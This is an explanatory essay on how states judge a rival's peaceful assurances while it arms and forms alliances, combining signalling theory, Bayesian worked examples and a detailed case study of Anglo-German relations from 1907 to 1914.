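# Judging a rival's assurances while it arms and gathers allies

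## Why assurances are hard to judge

In international relations, an assurance is a statement or promise that one party makes to convince a rival that it intends no harm. Governments give assurances in speeches, private letters and treaties, often while building up their own strength. This build-up can consist of troops, weapons and bases, of alliances and looser understandings called ententes, or, in a technology race, of laboratories and computing power. The party that receives the assurance (the reader) has to decide how far to trust the party that gave it (the sender), given the build-up.

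A state that plans an attack and a state that fears one behave alike. Both arm, look for allies and promise peace. The would-be attacker promises peace because the promise may keep its victim from preparing, while the fearful state does so because it doesn't want its neighbours to panic. An observer who looks only at the promise, or only at the arming, therefore learns very little about which kind of state it is facing.

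### Capability and intention

Capability is what a party could do, and intention is what it plans to do in given circumstances. Analysts can count tanks, at least roughly, but intentions are harder to judge, partly because they are conditional (a government may mean to fight only if someone attacks its ally) and partly because they change. The political scientist Robert Jervis observes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that a state which knows its rivals are benign today still cannot rule out that they will turn aggressive later, and cannot credibly guarantee its own future conduct either. New leaders come to power and new opportunities appear. Even a sincere assurance can therefore stop holding, and the government that gives it can't predict when any better than the one that receives it.

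A state can't avoid the problem of judging a rival's intentions by looking only at its capabilities, because most capabilities serve both attack and defence. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, recalls the disarmament talks between the world wars, where the French foreign minister argued that the only way to tell defensive arms from aggressive ones was to enquire into the intentions of the country holding them. That is circular if the arms were supposed to be the evidence about intentions. Jervis thinks the minister overstated his case, because some capabilities are more useful for defence. A state with only a line of forts, fixed guns and a small army to man them cannot occupy another country. But forts alone don't prove much about intentions. As he notes, Hitler built a line of them as well as Maginot, and forts on one frontier can free an army to attack across another.

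Offensive weapons are also weak evidence of an offensive plan. Jervis gives three situations in which a state satisfied with the status quo would still want the means to attack. Attack may be so much easier than defence that purely defensive forces cost too much. The state may need to retake ground lost in the first weeks of a war. Or it may have to carry the war into enemy territory, either because the enemy will not otherwise make peace or because the state has promised to help a third country. A state committed to defending many allies therefore often has to equip itself like an aggressor.

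### Cheap talk, indices and costly signals

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. The standard example is "We have no intention of attacking." Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* draws on the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's finding that such talk is more precise when the two parties' interests are closer. Precise communication is therefore harder for rivals, because adversaries "have incentives to mislead", as Trager writes in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*.

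What rivals say to each other can still matter. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining in which a threatened state can not only back down or stand firm but also find new allies, build arms, mobilise or strike first. In the model, an adversary's words alone can change what others believe about its intentions. One reason may be that a menacing statement can provoke those reactions, so a state with modest aims has reason to avoid it. If that is right, observers should usually learn more from a rival's threats, or from its sudden refusal to give an assurance, than from the assurance itself, which carries no such risk.

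In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can issue "on the cheap", from indices, which are evidence about its likely behaviour. Snyder (2000), in the profile *Robert Jervis*, describes an index as something too costly to fake, or too integral to the actor's make-up, and remarks that scholars now usually speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. But a costly signal is typically an act performed to convince someone, so the newer terms leave out indices that aren't addressed to anybody. An army that expects casualties, for example, needs field hospitals whether or not a foreign intelligence service is watching. Jervis was also interested in how actors manipulate indices. Once a sender learns which facts its rivals rely on, it has a motive to hide or stage them, which can make an index lose its value.

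The best-known analysis of costly signals, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two kinds. A leader can tie hands by creating costs that arise only if the leader later breaks the commitment, for instance by promising something so publicly that voters would punish a retreat. Or a leader can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Slantchev argues that military moves do both at once, and that scholars who looked only at the money spent were too quick to dismiss mobilisation as a signal. Reiter (2025), in the introductory chapter *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who proposed it in the 1950s as a way for the United States to make its promises to defend distant allies believable. Later writers have extended Fearon's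 list to four mechanisms and applied it to AI.

Most of this theory concerns threats, so it needs some care when applied to assurances. Mobilising an army is costly, so it shows that the sender cares a great deal about something, but not whether that is conquest or survival. Alliances are similarly ambiguous. Trager argues that when a great power publicly backs a weaker friend, its words are credible because the friend may grow bolder and drag the great power into a fight. An observer can learn from this that the great power is ready to fight, but not whether it would ever start a war.

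An assurance is good evidence of peaceful intentions only if giving it would mainly hinder a state with hostile plans. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) lists actions that scholars have proposed as meeting this condition: cutting military spending, passing up an easy chance to expand, investing in defensive rather than offensive technology, joining institutions that constrain the state, or publicly adopting a peaceful ideology before a domestic audience that would punish the government for departing from it. Each of these would hinder an expansionist state more than one with no wish to expand.

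### The security dilemma

States that want only safety could in principle do all of those things and relax. The security dilemma stops them, because one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe. Jervis contrasts this with domestic life, where a householder who puts bars on the windows alarms only burglars. No international authority can enforce a promise between states, so each state provides for its own protection, and the ships that guard one country's trade can also blockade another's.

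Jervis gives a small example of how the dilemma looks from inside a government. In a 1903 British army memorandum, the writer considered whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a "defensive advantage". If only Russia built, it would gain an "offensive advantage". If both built, the two lines would cancel out, at some expense. The writer concluded that Britain should build. Jervis notes that the writer never listed the fourth possibility, that neither side build. The writer also used different adjectives for railways to the same place, depending on who owned them.

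Jervis observes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders generally think their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they rarely try to see their actions through the other side's eyes. If a government believes its rival knows that the government's weapons are defensive, it sees no honest reason for the rival to object and takes any objection as proof of bad intent. Jervis found this reasoning in the 1949 Senate hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally suggested that no nation had cause to fear the treaty unless it was planning aggression. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed and, for any country that complained, recommended the biblical line that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Yet the Soviet Union would have protested whether it was frightened or predatory, so its protests could not show which it was.

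Misperception worsens the security dilemma, but the dilemma can exist without it. Glaser (1997) stresses in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that the dilemma gives states with compatible goals rational grounds for conflict, because each may understand the situation perfectly and still be unable to tell that the other is harmless.

### Two models with opposite advice

Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) sets out two accounts of how wars begin, and they imply opposite responses to a rival's build-up.

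In the spiral model, both sides mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for preparation to attack and responds with more of its own, so the cycle continues. Under this model, threats frighten the opponent into arming faster, so the better policy is to conciliate, explain, and offer restraint. The usual example is the First World War.

In the deterrence model, one side really is an aggressor, and it takes concessions as evidence that its opponents will not fight. It keeps pushing until they do, perhaps to its surprise. In such a case, early firmness would have been safer than conciliation. The usual example is the Second World War.

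Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the spiral model and the deterrence model as "similar in kind and opposite in substance". Both explain war as the result of a government choosing a policy that it expects to make the other side more cooperative, but that has the opposite effect. In the spiral model, governments wrongly expect threats to work, while in the deterrence model, governments wrongly expect appeasement to work or aggressors wrongly expect their victims to give in.

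So each model is correct for a different kind of sender. To choose between them, the reader has to know the sender's intentions, which are what is in dispute. The build-up doesn't settle the matter, because both models include one. A general preference for toughness or accommodation doesn't help either, because it amounts to assuming the answer. Nor does knowing the theory guarantee safety. Jervis remarks that people who are very alert to the security dilemma are more likely to mistake an aggressor for an insecure defender of the status quo.

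### What a convincing concession looks like

If a peaceful state could prove that it was peaceful, the choice between the models would be easy. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that costly signals can reassure if trustworthy actors will take greater risks to reach mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. In practice, a reassuring concession must be large enough that a hostile state would not make it, and small enough that a peaceful state can risk it.

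Yoder and Haynes explain Kydd's model with payoffs that make the condition concrete. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. A peaceful state gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if it exploits a cooperative partner. For a hostile state, these two payoffs are reversed. Either kind loses 1 if it cooperates and its partner doesn't, and gets 0 if neither cooperates. The first meeting is a trial with different stakes, so all its payoffs are multiplied by some factor.

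Now suppose each side starts by thinking there is only a 20% chance that the other is peaceful. Suppose also that peaceful states concede in the first round and hostile ones refuse, and that everyone takes that concession as proof of peaceful intent and that refusal as proof of hostility. The table gives the expected total over both rounds, so we can check whether either kind of state would gain by departing from this pattern.

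| First-round stakes (second round = 1) | Peaceful state: concede / refuse | Hostile state: concede / refuse | Who concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.04 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.10 / 0.20 | Only the peaceful state |
| 1.0 | 0.00 / 0.20 | −0.20 / 0.40 | Neither |

In the middle row, a peaceful state that concedes has a 20% chance of a peaceful partner, worth 1 now and 2 later, and an 80% chance of losing 0.5, which comes to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Refusing gives it a 20% chance of 0.5, or 0.1, so it concedes. The hostile state refuses because it would rather exploit a trusting partner at once than wait for a later opportunity, so a concession is evidence that a state is peaceful. In the top row, the trial is so small that a hostile state also concedes, in order to cheat when more is at stake, so a concession should not be treated as proof of peaceful intent. In the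 bottom row, even the peaceful state refuses, because conceding would expose it to too much risk.

With these payoffs and initial trust *t* below one half, the concession separates the two kinds when the first-round stakes lie between 2*t* and 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*). That range is 0.4 to about 0.67 at 20% trust, and 0.2 to 0.25 at 10%. Kydd's point is that some concession would work however suspicious the parties are, because the range never closes completely. But it becomes very narrow as trust falls, and a real government would have to choose stakes within it without knowing exactly how much its rival distrusts it or what its rival's payoffs are.

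Offensive realists, who hold that states must assume the worst about each other, call this the Goldilocks problem and doubt that the right conditions ever occur outside a model. Their doubt is part of a wider dispute about whether states can know each other's intentions at all. Yoder and Haynes tested the mechanism in a laboratory experiment. Stakes of intermediate size worked best, as Kydd's model implies, but the effect was much weaker than the theory predicts. Even the best signals left players quite uncertain, peaceful pairs often ended up competing anyway, and low initial trust did more damage than predicted. The subjects were not foreign ministers, but the result gives some reason to think that a concession may fail to convince a rival even when it objectively should.

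### A worked example in odds

Most people judging a rival's assurances have to combine many facts of mixed quality, because they never receive a single decisive concession. Bayes' rule provides a way to do this, and is simplest to use with odds. They start with the odds that an attack is coming and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new fact. This ratio is the probability of the fact if the rival plans to attack, divided by its probability if the rival does not.

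The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of attack starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The sender promises peace, as would 90% of attackers and 95% of non-attackers. It builds up its forces, as would 95% of attackers and 50% of non-attackers. The reader then discovers stocks of blood and ammunition close to the border, which 80% of attackers would place there but only 5% of non-attackers. The calculation assumes that, once we know whether the sender plans to attack, none of these three items makes another more or less likely.

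| Evidence | Attackers | Others | Likelihood ratio | Odds of attack afterwards | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Assurance | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% |
| Build-up | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 1 to 5 | 17% |
| Forward stocks | 80% | 5% | 16 | 16 to 5 | 76% |

The assurance barely changes the estimate, although nearly every sender who means peace gives one. The build-up nearly doubles the odds of an attack, although half of the harmless senders have one too. The stocks account for almost all of the change in the estimate, even though one attacker in five would not have shown them. The weight of a piece of evidence depends on how differently attackers and harmless senders behave. How common it is among attackers matters much less than people tend to think.

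This is also why searching for the stocks is useful even if the reader finds none. A proper search would find none 20% of the time if the sender planned to attack and 95% of the time if it didn't, so finding none lowers the chance of attack from 17% to about 4%. That reassures the reader far more than the sender's promise did.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the pieces of evidence are independent, and in practice they usually aren't. Suppose the build-up is part of a large exercise, and harmless senders that hold large exercises put out forward stocks 30% of the time instead of 5%. Then the last ratio drops from 16 to under 3, and the final figure is about 35%. Three reports that all trace back to one exercise are much weaker evidence than three separate facts. A sender that knows what the reader is watching can also weaken the ratio, by hiding its stocks if it means to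 attack or displaying them as a bluff if it does not.

The starting estimate matters too. Given the same three facts and the original ratios, a reader who began at 1% ends at about 23%, while one who began at 50% ends at 97%. Both have reasoned correctly, but they will probably still disagree about what to do. Jervis cites a basic finding of cognitive psychology that people's images of others change slowly and persist despite contrary evidence, so the readers' estimates may well stay further apart than the arithmetic requires.

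### What each error costs

Someone judging a rival's assurances can err by believing a false one or doubting a true one. Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, notes that overestimating and underestimating hostility have both led to war.

A state that believes a false assurance will be unprepared when the attack comes. How dangerous this is depends on how much warning the state needs. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, protected by the sea, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear and still stop it. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then and had to react to much fainter signs, so the two governments could have needed different policies even if they agreed on every fact.

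The harm from doubting a true assurance is easier to overlook, because there is no single day of disaster to point to. Some of the harm is extra spending on weapons, but Jervis argues that most of it comes from the lost gains from cooperation and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars. He suggests that France may have suffered this harm in the 1920s, when it kept a large army and moved quickly against any German assertiveness.

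If a precaution would prevent a loss *L* in an attack but cause a loss *C* if no attack came, it is worth taking once the chance of attack exceeds *C*/(*L* + *C*). A state for which an unprepared defeat is nine times as bad as a needless alarm should therefore act at 10%. In the worked example, it would take precautions from the outset, drop them after the assurance, when the chance of attack falls just below 10%, and resume them at the news of the build-up. A state that minds both errors equally has a threshold of 50% and should wait for news of the stocks. A warning system can't be judged by its mistakes alone, because a country like Austria ought to have more false alarms than a country like Britain.

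The hardest part of the reader's problem is that its own precautions can change the chance of attack, which the formula treats as fixed. The sender is watching too, and if it is frightened rather than hostile, it judges the reader's intentions partly by those precautions. Calling up reserves at a 17% chance of attack may be a sensible hedge, but it may also convince a nervous neighbour to strike first.

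## Britain and Germany, 1907 to 1914

Before the First World War, Britain and Germany each told the other that it wanted peace while strengthening itself in ways that made the other doubt this. Germany was building a battle fleet across the North Sea from Britain. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. France and Russia were already allies, and Germany lay between them. Britain's agreements with them, known as ententes, contained no promise to fight. British officials had to judge the purpose of the fleet, and German officials had to judge the purpose of the ententes.

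### The German fleet

The German parliament, the Reichstag, passed navy laws in 1898 and 1900 that fixed the size of the fleet and the pace of building. Amendments in 1906, 1908 and 1912 enlarged the programme. Because the laws were public, British officials could count German battleships years before they were launched. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, said publicly that Germany needed a fleet so strong that even the greatest naval power would not risk attacking it. This aim was partly defensive, but Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, finds that another central aim was to force Britain into a friendlier attitude.

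Sir Edward Grey, British foreign secretary since December 1905, proposed in May 1906 that the powers discuss limits on naval spending at the coming peace conference in The Hague. Kaiser Wilhelm II called this a trick to stop him building a big fleet. He thought another suggestion, exchanging building plans in advance, would give Britain time to stay ahead. Wilhelm often misjudged British motives, but his suspicion was reasonable here because a freeze benefits whichever side is already ahead. Britain therefore had reason to propose one whether or not its intentions were friendly.

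### Crowe's two theories and Sanderson's reply

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk in the Foreign Office, gave Grey a long paper on German aims, *Memorandum on the present state of British Relations with France and Germany* (Crowe, 1907). It started from a German assurance that had not lasted. In 1904 the German chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, had told the Reichstag that Germany had no objection to the Anglo-French entente and no reason to fear for its interests in Morocco. A year later, while France's ally Russia was losing a war against Japan, the German government cited those interests as grounds for threatening France.

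Crowe thought Germany had been bluffing in 1905 and had not wanted war. He thought it had expected France to give way and Britain not to stand by the French. The bluff failed, and Britain and France drew closer. He wrote that any anti-German character the entente now had was the direct effect of Germany's effort to break it up. This describes well how pressure produces the coalition it is meant to prevent. Yet Crowe insisted that no competent student of recent history could honestly have seen the entente as an offensive alliance. He recognised that German behaviour had frightened Britain and France, but gave much less thought to whether their behaviour might have frightened Germany.

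Later in the memorandum Crowe set out two theories of German policy. On the first, Germany was deliberately trying to dominate Europe and gain supremacy at sea, which would eventually threaten Britain's existence. On the second, it was a vigorous country seeking trade and influence wherever it peacefully could, and its more alarming behaviour came from confused and impulsive leadership rather than a plan for domination. Crowe argued that the British government didn't have to decide between them, because a Germany that had grown strong without such a plan could adopt one at any stage. Even if it never did, becoming dominant unintentionally would make it as dangerous to its neighbours as if it had planned to. On either theory, he concluded, Britain should be courteous, accept Germany's legitimate growth, refuse one-sided bargains and keep its lead at sea.

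If the same policy is best under both theories, nobody needs to find out which is true, and an assurance from Berlin hardly matters. The argument is attractive because it avoids the problem of judging intentions, but it assumes that British policy doesn't affect German policy. If Germany was merely clumsy, as the second theory holds, years of British suspicion and refusals might help to make it hostile, and then the two theories would call for different policies. The argument also applies to any growing country. As Mombauer notes, Crowe admitted in the same paper that having both France and Russia as enemies would frighten him more than Germany did.

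Lord Sanderson, the Foreign Office's senior official until 1906, replied to Crowe's memorandum in February 1907. He had taken part in many of the disputes that Crowe listed as evidence of German bad faith, and he remembered several as ordinary quarrels in which Germany was partly right. He described the Germans as hard bargainers who resented being left out of other people's settlements. He suggested that the British Empire must look to a foreigner reading British newspapers like a giant sprawled across the globe, with gouty fingers and toes that nobody could approach without making it scream. Crowe covered the reply with dissenting notes. Grey had already praised Crowe's memorandum and sent it to senior ministers.

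Sanderson objected mainly to the evidence. Crowe had found a pattern in twenty years of incidents, but he had chosen the incidents, and a German official could have drawn up a similar list against Britain. The list was therefore weaker support for Crowe's first theory than it looked, though this doesn't show that he was wrong about the danger.

### The naval scare of 1909

Late in 1908 the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, heard that Germany had secretly ordered dreadnoughts ahead of its published timetable. Britain had introduced this type of battleship in 1906, making earlier ones obsolete. German builders were supposedly collecting materials in November for ships they weren't due to begin until April. British planners had expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912, when Britain would have 18. According to Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*,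 they now thought 17 German dreadnoughts likely and 21 possible.

The rumours alarmed the Admiralty because it was no longer confident that Britain could outbuild a rival that started early. For years it had known that British yards could build more ships than anyone else's, and build them faster, but reports from Berlin cast doubt on this. Commander Philip Dumas, the naval attaché, toured the German yards in the summer of 1906 and estimated that at full capacity they could turn out nine of the largest battleships and three large armoured cruisers in two years and nine months, along with dozens of smaller ships. If speed was the aim, he estimated, six yards could each deliver an 18,000-ton battleship within two years.

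Even these figures caused no panic at first, because heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than a ship's hull. The pace of German shipbuilding therefore depended on the Krupp works at Essen. The plant was growing fast, by an average of 5.2 acres a year between 1903 and 1908. One informant about it, H. H. Mulliner, managed a British ordnance firm that would profit from any increase in naval orders, and the navy's controller asked for confirmation from an "unprejudiced source". Dumas visited Essen and saw new construction everywhere, though the company denied any special increase.

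The Admiralty had good evidence that Germany could speed up its shipbuilding, much of it gathered before the scare began. It had weaker evidence that Germany was doing so. The German government admitted that it had promised two contracts early, but said it had done this to get better prices from the shipbuilders and that the ships would not be ready any sooner. It told London verbally that it would not have 13 dreadnoughts before the end of 1912.

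British ministers wouldn't rely on a spoken statement of intent to protect the country's naval supremacy, since Berlin could change its plans. After months of argument they agreed to build eight dreadnoughts, having ordered only two the year before. David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, had dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exploiting the threat to get money. Seligmann shows that the intelligence was more than gossip, which counts against the idea that the Admiralty invented the danger.

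The surprise buildup Britain feared did not happen. Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service at the end of March 1912 and 13 at the end of that December, so its assurance was almost exactly right. The early contracts the British had noticed were real, but a government haggling with its shipbuilders would place early contracts just as a government planning a surprise would, so the likelihood ratio, as used in the worked example above, was not far above one.

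Britain's mistake was probably reasonable for an island that imported much of its food. A defeat at sea could have led to starvation or invasion, while a false alarm led to extra ships and a bigger budget. But because Britain prepared for the worst after every doubtful report, Germany could do little to reassure it by telling the truth.

### The Haldane mission

By 1912 both governments had reasons to want a settlement. France and Germany had again come close to war over Morocco the previous summer, and Lloyd George had warned Germany in a public speech that Britain would not accept being ignored. Germany was also preparing another naval law. In February the British cabinet sent Lord Haldane, the war minister, to Berlin. He had studied in Germany and was one of the ministers most sympathetic to it.

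Britain wanted Germany to limit its naval programme, and in return Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality. Either concession would have been evidence of peaceful intentions, because Germany would not want to cut its fleet if it planned to challenge the Royal Navy, and Britain would not want to sign away its freedom to fight if it planned to join an attack on Germany.

Each side's demand also threatened the other's safety. The German draft asked for benevolent neutrality if either country became entangled in a war in which nobody could call it the aggressor. Grey offered instead to declare that Britain would make no unprovoked attack on Germany and had joined no combination with that purpose. The two formulas had different consequences for France. If Austria-Hungary and Russia fought and the alliances drew in Germany and France, Berlin might say that others had forced the war on it.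 Britain might then have to stand by under the German draft while Germany defeated France, whereas Grey's wording would leave it free to intervene.

In a March 1912 message quoted by Mombauer, Grey candidly told the British ambassador in Berlin that Britain's hands were free, but that it might not be able to sit still while Germany crushed France, since it would probably have to fight later on. He also avoided the word neutrality because he thought it would raise false expectations. J. A. Pease, a cabinet minister, noted a further objection in his diary. A neutrality promise that left existing treaties in force would favour Germany, which was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy, because Britain had no continental alliance to exempt.

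Wilhelm regarded the fleet as his own affair, and he wouldn't give up the ships in the new naval law in return for a declaration that left Britain free to fight beside France. Britain's leaders thought a neutrality pledge was dangerous too, because France might make its own terms with Germany once it found out, and Britain could not easily win France back.

Grey also gave the Germans a personal assurance. He said he trusted the desire for peace of Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, Bülow's successor as chancellor, and that Bethmann could rely on British cooperation for as long as he held office. This was generous, but Germany needed an assurance that would outlast Bethmann's chancellorship. The failure to reach an agreement left Bethmann doubting Grey's reliability and even, according to the historian T. G. Otte, his honesty. Mombauer puts much of the blame on Berlin, which wanted an agreement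 only on the most favourable terms, but she also finds that Grey's officials had little desire for one.

Relations then improved anyway. By 1913 Britain had effectively won the naval race, and Germany was putting its money into the army to keep up with Russia. Crowe remarked that February that relations were more cordial partly because the two governments had stopped discussing arms limitation. His remark implies that the Haldane mission had hurt relations, which is plausible. Governments tend to refuse concessions they can't safely make, and both sides had been treating refusals as evidence of hostility.

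### Grey's answers in the House of Commons

Meanwhile the entente was becoming more than a settlement of colonial disputes. Since the first Moroccan crisis, British and French staff officers had been discussing how they might fight together. Grey had authorised these talks in 1906 after consulting only three other ministers. When he finally described them to Parliament on 3 August 1914 (the history website The Lonsdale Battalion reproduces the speech), he said that a general election had made it impossible to summon the cabinet and that the talks had always been understood to leave the government free. He also read out a letter of November 1912 in which Britain and France agreed to discuss whether to act together if either expected an unprovoked attack. The letter did not oblige them to act.

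Russia wanted something similar, and when Grey accompanied the king to Paris in late April 1914, French ministers asked him to open staff talks with the Russians. A few days later, on 28 April, the member of parliament Joseph King asked whether Grey was aware of recent demands for "a further military understanding" between Britain, France and Russia, with a view to joint action on the Continent. He also asked whether Britain was still free of any obligation to fight there. According to Hansard (1914), the official record of Parliament, Grey answered the first question "in the negative" and the second by referring to a March 1913 statement by the prime minister, H. H. Asquith. Asquith had said that Britain was under no undisclosed obligation to take part in any war.

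The cabinet approved naval talks with Russia in the middle of May. By June German newspapers were covering them widely, and on 11 June King and another member of Parliament asked Grey directly whether Britain had made a naval agreement with Russia or was negotiating one. Grey again cited Asquith's statement that if war broke out, no unpublished agreement would restrict the freedom of the government or Parliament to decide whether Britain should take part. He added that no negotiations had been concluded that would make this less true, that none were in progress, and that none were likely as far as he could judge.

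Grey's June answer was literally true. The word "such" limited his denial to talks that would bind Britain to fight, and the naval talks, like those with France, were non-binding. But King had asked about a naval agreement, and almost anyone listening would have concluded that none was under discussion. In his memoirs Grey defended the answer as true but conceded that it had not answered the question. He thought Parliament was entitled to know of commitments but could not expect to hear about preparations for possible wars.

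Grey's April answer is harder to defend. King had asked about demands, and Grey had just come back from hearing one. The answer can be defended on a narrow reading, because King asked about a military understanding for action on the Continent and Grey was prepared to consider naval talks with Russia. But that defense would not satisfy somebody who wanted to know whether the entente was changing.

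Britain may also have been less free than Grey said. Lord Loreburn, who had been lord chancellor in the same government, wrote in 1919 that Grey and Asquith had put the country in a position towards France in which they found they could not refuse to fight, and that they had denied this to Parliament and probably to themselves. The French ambassador's dismay on 1 August 1914, when British neutrality still seemed possible, suggests that he too thought Britain was bound to fight. But as late as 29 July, Mombauer writes, only Grey and Winston Churchill in the cabinet favoured intervention, and ministers reached no firm decision until 2 August. A government that knew it was bound would hardly have spent those days arguing about whether to fight. Grey's assurance that Britain was free was therefore true in law and largely true in practice, but he gave the false impression that nothing was happening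 with Russia.

### The spy in the Russian embassy

The German Foreign Ministry did not need to interpret Grey's wording, because Benno von Siebert, a secretary in the Russian embassy in London, had for years been passing copies of the embassy's correspondence to Berlin. The ministry therefore knew about the naval talks almost from the beginning, and it leaked the story to a Berlin newspaper in the hope that publicity would stop the talks.

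The leak made the issue public but did not settle it. *Naval Convention*, a news telegram of 1 June in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, reports that one German newspaper announced Britain had turned Russia and France down because it wanted good relations with Germany. In another newspaper, Theodor Schiemann, an academic close to the Kaiser, called for a definite official statement. Grey answered ten days later. The public could choose to believe him, but Bethmann had reason to doubt his answer because he had seen the Russian documents.

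Bethmann described the effect of the talks to his private secretary, Kurt Riezler, whose diary dates the conversation to 7 July 1914, nine days after the assassination of the Austrian heir, Franz Ferdinand. According to the entry, in Mombauer's translation, Bethmann took the talks very seriously, together with the prospect of a landing in Pomerania, on Germany's Baltic coast. He called them "the last piece in the chain". He also spoke of Russia's rapidly growing strength and Austria-Hungary's decline, and Riezler wrote that he had not realised things were so bad. Historians have disputed whether Riezler wrote the July entries at the time or reworked them later, so the exact phrases may not be reliable, but what they describe fits other evidence of German alarm.

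Bethmann's information was accurate, but he seems to have inferred too much from it. The Russian naval staff hoped to carry out a landing in Pomerania with the help of British merchant ships, but Britain had not agreed to this. The papers came from the Russian embassy, so they showed what Russia wanted from the talks more clearly than what Britain would accept. The talks had not produced an agreement by the time war began. British motives were largely defensive, because officials feared that Russia would tire of Britain and strike a bargain with Germany.

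The denial probably did more harm than the talks. Had Grey said in June that naval officers were in contact and that this obliged nobody to do anything, Berlin could have checked the claim against the stolen papers and found it roughly true. The papers instead showed that his answer was evasive. According to Mombauer, the news of the talks destroyed what little trust Bethmann still had in Grey and convinced Wilhelm that Grey was a liar. Berlin therefore trusted Grey much less by 9 July, when, by his own record, he was franker with the German ambassador, Prince Lichnowsky, and told him that Britain had no binding agreement with France or Russia but that military and naval conversations had taken place.

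### Russia's army and the year 1917

The talks frightened Bethmann partly because of a Russian build-up that had little to do with Britain. Russia was recovering from its defeat by Japan and had begun a large expansion of its army, with new railways to carry troops west. The programme was due to be finished in 1917. Germany's plan for a two-front war depended on beating France while Russia was still assembling its forces, and faster railways would take away that time.

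British diplomats understood that Germany feared Russia's growing military strength. In March 1914 the ambassador in St Petersburg, Sir George Buchanan, reported that Germany's predominance in Europe would soon end once Russia completed its military expansion, and that Germany might be tempted to start a war before then. He concluded that Britain should stand by Russia during those dangerous years, although Germany might strike early because it feared Russia.

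Bethmann said in July that the future belonged to Russia, which lay on Germany like an ever heavier nightmare. On 18 July the foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, told Lichnowsky that Russia would be ready to attack in a few years and would then overwhelm Germany with numbers. Jagow's forecast of Russian numbers was reasonable, but he was guessing that Russia would use them to attack. A government that treats such a guess as settled will give almost no weight to a peaceful assurance in 1914, since even a sincere one would not show what Russia intended to do in 1917. This fear helps explain why German leaders were willing to risk war in a crisis they might have calmed, though it does not make a German war defensive.

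### Historians on Grey

Historians still dispute whether British policy made any difference. Otte (2013), in *Détente 1914*, argues that relations with Germany were improving on the eve of the war. He reconstructs a secret mission to Germany that Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, planned for the summer of 1914 but never made. Otte attributes the thaw to the revival of Russian power, which gave Britain less reason to arrange its whole policy around the German threat. *Postponing the Evil Day* makes the related point that Russia was the only other power that straddled both Europe and Asia and so touched British interests on both continents.

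In his later book on the July crisis, Otte argues that the naval talks killed the "tender plant" of détente once the spy had exposed them. He has also speculated that Britain might have decided differently if the crisis had come a year later. There was certainly some warmth between the two countries. A 1914 report in Papers Past describes relations between the two cabinets as "absolutely trustful", although it also says that Germany had rejected a British offer of a year's pause in naval building. But diplomats say such things easily, and Tyrrell never went, so it's hard to know how much strain the détente could have withstood.

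More critical historians place British actions earlier in the chain of causes. Keith Wilson has argued that the Foreign Office invented a German threat because it suited a policy of staying close to France and Russia. Christopher Clark, in *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), describes an anti-German group around Grey whose members gained more control over policy and wrote sceptical notes in the margins of favourable reports from Germany. Clark also considers Grey's attempt at mediation in July 1914 half-hearted and indifferent to Austria-Hungary's position.

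There is good evidence that friendliness towards Germany was difficult for Grey. In 1907 the Foreign Office worried that a visit by the Coldstream Guards band would upset the French, because several Anglo-German visits had already taken place that year. The king remarked that the entente must be very fragile if a band could break it. Reassuring Germany might unsettle France, and Grey usually put France first.

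Mombauer accepts that the Foreign Office was biased, but thinks the bias was largely a response to German conduct. When Wilhelm visited England in 1911, for example, he said that Germany would fight if it wished to, with or without British permission, and that it had beaten the French once and would beat them again. Mombauer also argues that Berlin had plenty of warning that Britain would support France. Lichnowsky repeated this warning so often that Jagow wrote to him in February 1914 asking him to be more optimistic about the English. She thinks that in July Vienna was set on a reckoning with Serbia, Berlin was determined to support it, and nothing Grey said would have changed either decision.

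Mombauer's case is persuasive about Austria-Hungary, which declared war on Serbia on 28 July and bombarded Belgrade while Grey was still trying to arrange mediation. It is less consistent about Germany. She writes both that German leaders clung until the last days to the illusion that Britain would stay neutral and that they regarded British intervention as a near certainty. Perhaps different leaders believed different things, or the same leaders wavered. The warning that Lichnowsky sent from London on 29 July was firmer than British policy, since the cabinet had only put off deciding whether to intervene. If German leaders took the warning at face value and still went ahead, that supports her case.

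British policy did once appear to change German plans. On 1 August Lichnowsky misunderstood a conversation with Grey and reported that Britain would stay neutral if Germany did not attack France. Wilhelm briefly tried to halt the advance in the west and send the army against Russia instead, until London corrected the mistake. The episode suggests that Britain could still affect which countries Germany attacked, but not that Wilhelm would have called off the war with Russia.

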